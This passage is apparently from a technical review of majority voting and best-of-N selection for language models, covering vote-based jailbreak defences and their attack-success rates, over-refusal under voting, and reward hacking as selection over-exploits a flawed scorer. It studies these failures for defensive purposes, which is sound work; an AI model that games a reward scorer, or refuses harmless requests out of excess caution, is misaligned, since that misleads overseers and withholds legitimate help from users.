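The method relies on the fact that a small change to the text can stop some jailbreaks from working. In the earlier formulas, p′, the chance of a harmful reply to a randomly altered copy, replaces p, the chance of a harmful reply to the original prompt. If p is 0.9 but p′ is only 0.2, a vote over five copies cuts the risk from 0.9 to 0.058, which no vote over samples of the original prompt could do. But if p is 0.1 and the changes raise p′ to 0.6, the same vote raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.68.

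Scrambling the text also makes harmless requests harder for the model to handle. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off between robustness and normal performance, and replaces the character changes with rewordings meant to keep the meaning.

A more recent experiment suggests that the bad case, where p′ is higher than p, may really occur. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven defences, one of which was a vote over four copies with 10% of the characters changed. They used two open models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses readily. An automated attacker prepared prompts for 100 harmful requests, once against the undefended model and once against the vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran both sets of prompts with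 and without the vote:

| Model | Prompts prepared against | Attack success without the vote | Attack success with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | the undefended model | 76% | 54% |
| Vicuna-7B | the vote | 74% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | the undefended model | 15% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | the vote | 42% | 53% |

The vote clearly helped Vicuna, but it did not help Llama-2 and may have made it worse. In the last row, 23 requests got a harmful reply only with the vote and 12 got one only without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

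Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that character changes can disrupt a refusal as well as an attack. If a model's refusals are this fragile, most of the altered copies get a compliant reply, and the vote returns one of those replies. In another of their comparisons, Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 prompts without the vote and 4 with it. The two sets of prompts were different, so this is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. The vote still stopped every attempt on Llama-2 that used the older type of attack the defence was designed for. I would not generalise from a 2023 model to current ones, but the result is a good reason to measure p′ before deploying such a vote.

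### No direct test of over-refusal

The same experiment provides the closest evidence of how voting affects harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that voting over altered copies of each prompt raised Vicuna's false refusals from 8% to 20% on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious, false refusals rose from 16% to 31%.

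A majority vote reduces refusals on prompts that the model refuses less than half the time. The increase therefore means that altering the text made the model refuse more often, that the model already refused some of these prompts most of the time, or both. Testing a single altered copy without a vote would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include that test.

No published experiment seems to have compared false refusals with and without a plain majority vote over samples of one unchanged prompt. Jordan already has much of the data for such a comparison, with ten direct replies from each of nine models to each of 60 questions, and plans to release the label of every reply. A researcher could then estimate refusal rates from some of the replies and take votes over the others. The questions cover a narrow range, and a proper test would also include harmful requests,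 to show whether models that answer more harmless questions under voting also comply with more harmful ones.

### Training a model on its own majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning uses majority voting to train the model. The model produces many replies to each prompt, and software extracts a short answer from each and finds the most common one. Replies with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded replies more likely, without anyone checking whether the majority answer was right.

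In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. They trained five small Qwen and Llama models on competition maths problems mixed with jailbreak prompts from one of three collections, using 64 votes per prompt. Before and after training, they measured the share of harmful replies to other jailbreak prompts from the same collection. This gave 15 combinations of model and collection.

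In 12 of these, fewer than half of the replies were harmful at the start. The share of harmful replies fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1% in the other. For Qwen-1.5B, for instance, it fell from 36% to 2% on one collection. In what Khattar and colleagues call safety amplification, refusals win most of the votes, so training reinforces refusing.

Results were less consistent for the three combinations that started out mostly harmful. Qwen-1.5B rose from 82% to 94%, as expected from amplification, but Llama-8B went from 90% to 88%, and Qwen-0.5B fell from 74% to zero.

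Khattar and colleagues attribute the weaker amplification of harm to the software's use of the last token of each reply as the vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while the endings of harmful replies vary widely. If 26% of 64 replies are refusals, their votes, about 17, could easily beat those of 47 harmful replies with many different endings. This may be what happened to Qwen-0.5B, although it doesn't explain why Qwen-1.5B moved in the opposite direction. It is also an example of the sorting problem with free text.

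The drops in harmfulness also deserve some caution. When Khattar and colleagues trained on maths problems alone, harmfulness moved by 6 points or less in 14 of 15 cases, but Llama-3B's fell from 35% to 5% on one collection of jailbreak prompts. It fell only to 16% when prompts from that collection were added to the training data, so votes on harmful prompts can't be the main explanation there. Adding jailbreak prompts also left the models worse at maths, with Llama-3B reaching between 18.1% and 21.7% accuracy instead of 31.5%. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases on unrelated problems. Khattar and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety may be over-refusal or a general loss of ability.

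Training on votes over harmless prompts had the opposite effect on safety. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts to the maths problems instead, harmful replies to jailbreak prompts increased in all five models:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% |
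| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% |

Their explanation is that rewarding the model for following harmless instructions also made it more willing to follow harmful ones. Majority voting at answer time can't cause this spillover, because it leaves the model unchanged and affects only the current request.

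## Does majority voting make answers more truthful?

The case for voting on factual questions is Condorcet's argument about juries. If each of 25 voters has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. Different voters are wrong on different questions, so the wrong voters are rarely a majority on any one question.

The argument needs the errors to be at most weakly correlated. Voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another, because a common cause such as a misleading witness is enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Samples from one model share their training data, their weights and the wording of the question. Let p be the chance that one voter is right, and ρ the correlation between one voter being right and another being right. The share of right votes among N voters then has the variance

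p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to show where Condorcet's guarantee fails. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the share of right votes approaches p. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so the majority can be wrong even in a very large group.

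Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, but they are correlated across questions because all the samples on a hard question face the same difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of yes-or-no questions and a 10% chance on the rest. A single sample is right 74% of the time, the correlation between samples (ρ) is 0.53, and voting can raise accuracy to at most 80%. On other mixes of questions, voting can lower accuracy even though most single samples are right, as in the earlier examples with unsafe answers.

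### A test on yes-or-no questions

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on questions whose answers could not be checked automatically. Its title at the machine-learning conference ICML is *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The study used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 answers per question at each temperature, 0.7 and 1.0. The questions included 100 from BoolQ, 100 from the common-sense test Com2Sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

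The table gives accuracy in percent at temperature 1.0, for an average single answer and then for a majority vote of 25:

| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
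| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

Voting brought no consistent gain, but the tests were small. The largest improvement in the table is 5.9 points, for GPT-oss-20B on BoolQ, and the 95% confidence interval for that voting result is 72% to 88%. Tests this small could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, so they are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

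The Com2Sense results look much worse for voting, but they are hard to believe. GPT-oss-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time and its majority votes only 38.9%, and two other models show similar drops. For this to happen, an average of at least 39% of the samples must have been right on the questions the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often change when the temperature changes, but the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the drops, and a fault in the prompts or the scoring seems more likely than a real effect of voting.

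Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried four other rules: taking the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected each answer to be, and a rule known as "surprisingly popular". The last rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and also know that most people don't.

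None of the four rules helped consistently. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer that the "surprisingly popular" rule rejected was right 80% of the time. Weighting by the models' stated confidence did little because that confidence was related to agreement almost as strongly as to being right.

### Models make the same mistakes

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question. The rate was highest for GPT-oss-20B, at 6.6%, and lowest for Gemma-3-4B, at 0.4%. When a stable answer is wrong, sampling more widely won't fix it.

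Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled votes from all five models, for 125 votes per question, and still found no consistent gain. To test whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts, the researchers had each model choose A, B, C or D for the same 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall preferences for each letter would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa reached 0.35 for some pairs. The strings contain no facts, so shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, and the models must react to meaningless text in partly similar ways. The test can't show how much these shared habits matter on real questions, where knowledge also plays a part.

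Models often make the same mistakes on real questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, against 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. The correct answer was among the votes on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often failed to select it.

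*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to votes from 28 language models. In that model, if the voters' errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee gets. Panels of judge models have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

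### Why voting works better in mathematics

Voting clearly helps with some kinds of reasoning. According to Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Wang and colleagues found gains of 5 to 17 percentage points when they introduced self-consistency. They counted final answers and used no checker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that sampling works in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers, but that can't explain these gains.

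A better explanation is that mathematical mistakes often lead to different numbers. If 40% of samples give the right number and the rest are spread over a dozen wrong ones, the right number wins the vote. With the same 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, so the wrong answer wins.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from two mathematics collections, AIME and the easier MATH, and looked at problems where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, the leading wrong answer made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On MATH it made up 65% to 87%, but the majority answer was rarely wrong there. They describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for voting, which seems mistaken, because all wrong votes on such a question go to the same answer. Their prompts also asked for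 "just YES or NO", while Wang and colleagues had their models write out reasoning before each answer, which gives samples more chance to differ.

### Hard science questions

Four-option questions on difficult science are an intermediate case. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A majority vote of 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna had fixed the main predictions in advance and confirmed them on 151 questions set aside for testing.

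Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both results can be true because most of the losses are small and a few gains are large. Suppose the right answer gets 10% of the samples on three questions and 50% on a fourth, where the rest are split between several wrong answers. A vote over many samples loses the 10% chance of a right answer on each of the first three questions and gains almost 50 points on the fourth. Accuracy falls on three of the four questions, but the average rises by about 5 points. The headline figure therefore overstates the harm from voting, since much of what voting removed was a small chance of getting the answer right by luck.

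The wrong majorities seem to arise simply because a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, so independent samples often agree on it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gives each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulated wrong votes showed nearly as much agreement as real ones from held-back runs.

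For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The way the data were gathered may explain the remaining agreement. The samples came from Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences could differ from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such differences, their simulation produced more than enough agreement to make up the shortfall.

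Majority voting therefore succeeds on a question when the right answer is the most common one among the samples, however small its lead, and fails otherwise. Being able to check the answer afterwards doesn't change the result of a plain vote, but a checker can help by finding a right answer that only a few samples give.

Most of this evidence comes from models well behind today's best, and voting can't improve much on a model that already gets nearly every question right. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results within a small budget. The errors that remain in stronger models may still be stable. Bahuguna cites a study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, where the models were right about 90% of the time. In 60% of their errors, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the rewordings of the question.

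### What a vote hides from the user

A vote can also hide how uncertain a model is. Majorities of 13 to 12 and 25 to 0 produce the same reply, and a program that extracts only the final answer also drops any doubts in the written reasoning. A single sample hides the disagreement too, but a user can discover it by asking again. If 70% of a model's samples are "yes", two single replies contradict each other 42% of the time, while two votes of 25 samples each do so only 3% of the time, even though the model is no more certain.

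None of these experiments tested whether models lie under pressure, which the MASK benchmark measures. According to the earlier voting formula, majority voting would make lies more frequent on any question where the model lies in most of its samples.

The most direct measurement of false confidence under voting comes from medicine. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. For most of the eight models in the voting experiment, Wind and colleagues compared the most common of 20 answers with a single greedy answer.

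They counted a response as dangerous overconfidence if it was wrong, picked a risky option and had a confidence of at least 0.80. Confidence here means agreement among the samples, on a scale where 1 means that all of them chose the same option. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the eight models:

| Material the model received | Accuracy, single → vote | High-risk errors, single → vote | Dangerous overconfidence, vote |
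|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 79.3 → 80.0 | 9.4 → 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Retrieved radiology articles | 80.8 → 81.2 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Evidence written by clinicians, plus one distracting sentence | 94.5 → 94.6 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 2.2 |

With the question alone, about three quarters of the high-risk errors that survived the vote had strong agreement. We can't tell from the study whether voting increased dangerous overconfidence, because a single greedy answer has no agreement to measure. But voting removed very few of the dangerous errors, and showing doctors the level of agreement would often have falsely reassured them. Across all 34 models in the wider study, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

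Wind and colleagues got similar results when they took votes among groups of three different models. One group consisted of the large models Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. Given only the question, this group got 14.5% of the questions wrong, and all three models chose the same wrong option on about half of those. Evidence written by clinicians helped far more than any vote, but the clinicians knew the right answers, so the improvement is an upper limit on how much good sources could help.

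### Disagreement as a reason not to answer

An operator can use the same samples differently, by returning an answer only when they agree. Mehta compared this with voting, using four models that answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from several passages. The models worked as agents that searched for passages and read them before answering, and Mehta ran each one ten times per question. All figures are percentages:

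| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting added 0 to 2 points. Answering only when three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models and about 1 for Gemini. Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early wrong steps, such as a bad search, which can commit an agent to a wrong answer and tend to recur across runs.

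The two gains aren't quite comparable, because voting answers every question and the stricter rule skips the harder ones. Counting wrong answers per 100 questions is fairer. For GPT-5, abstaining cuts wrong answers from about 20 to 7, but it also cuts right answers from about 80 to 49. Depending on the system, a single run would have been right on 58% to 71% of the declined questions. Losing that many right answers is a serious drawback for a general assistant, and it resembles over-refusal. Abstaining may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, or where a person can take over the declined questions.

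Some of the remaining errors came from Mehta's scoring, which compared strings of text. When models answered a hard question consistently but were marked wrong, about 30% of the answers were right in substance, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Abstaining when a model's sampled answers disagree helps only if they tend to disagree when the majority answer is wrong, and on GPQA Diamond they often don't. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52% of that benchmark's results. Keeping only results with at least 80% agreement lowered this to 48%, because most of the wrong answers also had strong agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often, and on the same questions the filter lowered its error rate from 48% to 36%. In Bahuguna's experiment, keeping questions with at least 75% agreement raised Qwen's accuracy from 36.9% to 52.5% but lowered Llama's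 from 31.3% to 28.6%. Operators therefore can't assume the filter will help without testing it on the model and questions they plan to use.

Systems can also decide during sampling whether to abstain. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps sampling while it estimates the gap between the two leading answers, and abstains if the gap looks too small to settle within the budget. On MATH, a small Qwen model using this method answered about half the questions and got 82.5% of those right. The method's statistical guarantees cover only which answer the model gives most often. Liu and colleagues point out that if that answer is wrong, the method identifies it just as confidently.

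Another option is to answer every question and report the split, such as "20 of 25 samples gave this answer". This is more honest than returning the majority answer alone, because it shows how consistent the model was. But a reader would probably take it to mean an 80% chance of being right. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's answers with at least that much agreement were right only about half the time. An operator who wants to show a probability has to measure how often answers at each level of agreement are right, using questions with known answers.

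## Why does best-of-N selection eventually favour the wrong answers?

Unlike majority voting, best-of-N selection can return an answer that only a few samples give, if the reward model scores it highest. This helps when that answer is right, but it can also be wrong, and a larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score.

### The winner's curse

The winner of an auction tends to overpay, because the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-N selection. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so top-scoring responses are overrated more often than ordinary ones.

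Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top score among 16 samples is then about 2.5 on average, half from quality and half from error. With 256 samples, it is about 4, split the same way. The score overstates the quality by a larger amount, but the quality still rises from about 1.25 to 2, so the winner's curse alone doesn't make the answers worse.

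Quality falls as N grows only if errors are unusually common among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one sample in 200 is a polished wrong answer with a quality of −1 and a score of 6. A batch of 16 has an 8% chance of containing such a sample, and a batch of 256 has a 72% chance. The average quality of the selected answer drops from about 1.1 at N = 16 to −0.2 at N = 256, which is worse than picking a sample at random.

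Real reward models make mistakes of this kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a word problem about three people's laundry. The reward model placed a long, neatly numbered solution in the top 0.2% of responses, although the solution halved the wrong person's laundry and got the wrong answer.

### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the model's distribution of answers, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each response, averaged over the responses that selection returns. It is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

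For best-of-N selection, the calculation needs only the rank of each response. Let u be the share of the model's samples that score lower than a given response, so that a single sample is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its probability density is therefore N u^(N−1), and

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

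With natural logarithms, the formula gives a KL divergence of 1.84 at N = 16 and 4.55 at N = 256, so taking 16 times as many samples makes the divergence only about 2.5 times as large. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. For instance, a model that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of zero at every N.

Best-of-N selection also can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a response in one sample, the chance that best-of-N selects it is at most 256 in a million when N is 256.

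### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

To find out how true quality changes with N, researchers would need people to judge a great many responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model. This model labelled the training data for other reward models, the proxies. The researchers then selected responses with a proxy and checked them with the gold model. The gold reward from best-of-N selection closely followed the curve

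R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where R is the gain over a single sample and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence.

This decline is slow as N increases. If the gain peaks at N = 16, two thirds of the maximum remains at N = 256, and the gain reaches zero only at about N = 4,200. An operator could easily go well past the best N without noticing, because the answers would still be better than single samples.

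Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. For the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar. A forum summary of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew by about as much as it did for smaller models, so a better model doesn't make up for a weak scorer.

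The design cannot detect errors that the proxies share with the gold model. The gold model is itself a learned model, and the proxies learn from its labels. If it overrates long answers, the proxies will probably do so too, and selecting longer answers will register as an improvement.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the best setting of a selection method its hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising while the true reward falls. As an example, let the true reward of a response with rank u be u − u^20. It rises with the proxy score for the lowest 85% of responses, then falls to zero at the very top. Averaging over the density N u^(N−1) gives a true reward of N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 20):

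| N | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.07 |

The threshold here is four or five samples. By N = 20, the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy rank has risen at every step.

The main theorem of Khalaf and colleagues states that the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. It assumes that the true reward is bounded and that a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, which best-of-N selection does. The paper also assumes that each response has a unique score and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing scores with ranks makes the second of these nearly harmless. Four cases follow, depending on how the true reward changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the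 ranking:

| Among the lowest-scoring responses | Among the highest-scoring responses | Effect of more selection |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | True reward rises | Steady improvement |
| True reward rises | True reward falls | Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) |
| True reward falls | True reward rises | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| True reward falls | True reward falls | Steady decline |

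Reward hacking is only one of the four cases, although the paper calls this result the inevitability of reward hacking. If the scorer ranks the best responses correctly, drawing more samples keeps improving the selected answer.

The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses ranked between 0.55 and 0.65 or above 0.999, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward is 0.101 with one sample, 0.122 with two, 0.021 with ten and 0.632 with 1,000. It has two turning points, although every assumption of the theorem holds. The proof fails because it applies a rule about fixed functions to a function that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself has at most one turning point along the proxy ranking, as in the example with u − u^20. Otherwise, an operator who tests a few values of N may find a peak that is not the highest one.

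### Is best-of-N the wrong method, or just badly tuned?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that choosing N well is not always enough. They measure a scorer's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. Selection makes any response at most N times as likely, so the average squared error on the selected responses is at most Nε², and the average error at most ε√N. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε = 0.05 could be off by an average of up to 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.8 at N = 256. With a small N, however, the batch may not contain a good response.

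These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss does grow with √N. They also prove that even the best N can leave a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas a better algorithm achieves a loss proportional to ε. For a scorer with ε = 0.01, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Their algorithm, called InferenceTimePessimism, picks a response at random with a weight of

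max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets how cautious the choice is and λ makes the average weight equal to 1. A very high score raises a response's chance of selection only in proportion, so it no longer guarantees a win. For any fixed β, the loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N once N is large enough. Performance can still decline as N grows, but only down to that limit.

In their experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered questions from three collections, and four reward models scored the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample, for best-of-N selection with N = 8,192 and then for the pessimistic algorithm:

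| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Even with 8,192 samples, best-of-N selection was worse than a single sample in only two of the twelve cases, both with the smallest reward model. Pessimism helped most with the two smaller reward models and made little difference with Llama-RM. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best N.

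Other studies of reasoning problems differ on what happens at large N. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that searching with a learned scorer beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few, but fell behind it as they increased. The scorers misranked candidates, and this happened with two 7-billion-parameter models on both GSM8K and MATH. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model check its own candidates, and performance kept improving as they scaled up the search. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance above that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A good enough scorer can therefore postpone the decline beyond any N an operator would pay for.

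In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply to the theory of Huang and colleagues, who included Block, by measuring success differently. They use the win-rate, which is the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary sample in a direct comparison, and they measure the scorer by how often it ranks two ordinary samples wrongly. Under these definitions, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no algorithm that draws and scores samples can do much better in the worst case. Large values of N still cause reward hacking.

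The two results are compatible because the average reward depends on how bad the bad answers are and the win-rate doesn't. Suppose selection makes 98% of answers one point better and the other 2% a hundred points worse. The selected answers win nearly every comparison, but the average reward falls by about one point. Sriraman and Block point out that reward models learn from comparisons and that a true numerical reward may not exist. This is a good argument for using the win-rate to compare writing styles, but a weaker one where a rare answer could do serious harm. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues also expect well-tuned best-of-N selection to do well.

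Sriraman and Block also propose stopping the decline by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples. In the example with u − u^20, picking from the top quarter of a large batch gives an average true reward of 0.68. This is higher than the maximum of 0.63 for best-of-N selection, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it. The operator still has to choose the fraction carefully, because picking from the top hundredth would give only 0.09.

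### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N selection picks one of the N samples with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every sample is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N selection. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, using an artificial proxy that was accurate except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the fault affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary selection once N reached roughly 50.

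Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with average μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. In theory, the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence comes from reweighting every possible response by the exponential of its score, but that takes far too much computation. At the same average proxy reward, Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence within 0.007 of that optimum, and μ is the only setting to choose. It raises the proxy reward efficiently but doesn't make the proxy more accurate. In the experiments, its true reward rose and then collapsed, as it did with a fixed N.

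A procedure called HedgeTune provides the protection by choosing N, λ or μ. It uses responses with both proxy and true scores to look for the setting at which slightly more selection no longer changes the average true reward. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger one, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. A well-chosen setting kept the peak reward where reward hacking occurred, but if the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, it was best to ignore the proxy altogether. An operator needs true scores to find this out, and these must come from people, a stronger judge or a known answer.

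### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues correct the scores instead of weakening the selection. Their method, "caution", trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's prediction error is larger for responses unlike those it was trained on, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score. The idea is that a reward model is least reliable on unusual responses, which large batches are more likely to include.

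They used Llama-3.2-3B with the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples per question, and trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N and then the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
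| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but didn't remove it. On the two harder tests, dropping the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking response gave the best results.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty favours responses that put the answer in the requested format. An accuracy of about 12% on MATH-500 is very low for this model, which suggests strict marking. The penalty could also reject a correct but unusual solution, which is the kind of answer best-of-N selection is meant to find.

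### Choosing N from past data

An operator who keeps ordinary best-of-N selection can still try to choose N well. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the effect of any N from one past response per prompt and a record of how it turned out, which many operators already have. HedgeTune, by contrast, needs a true score for every sampled response.

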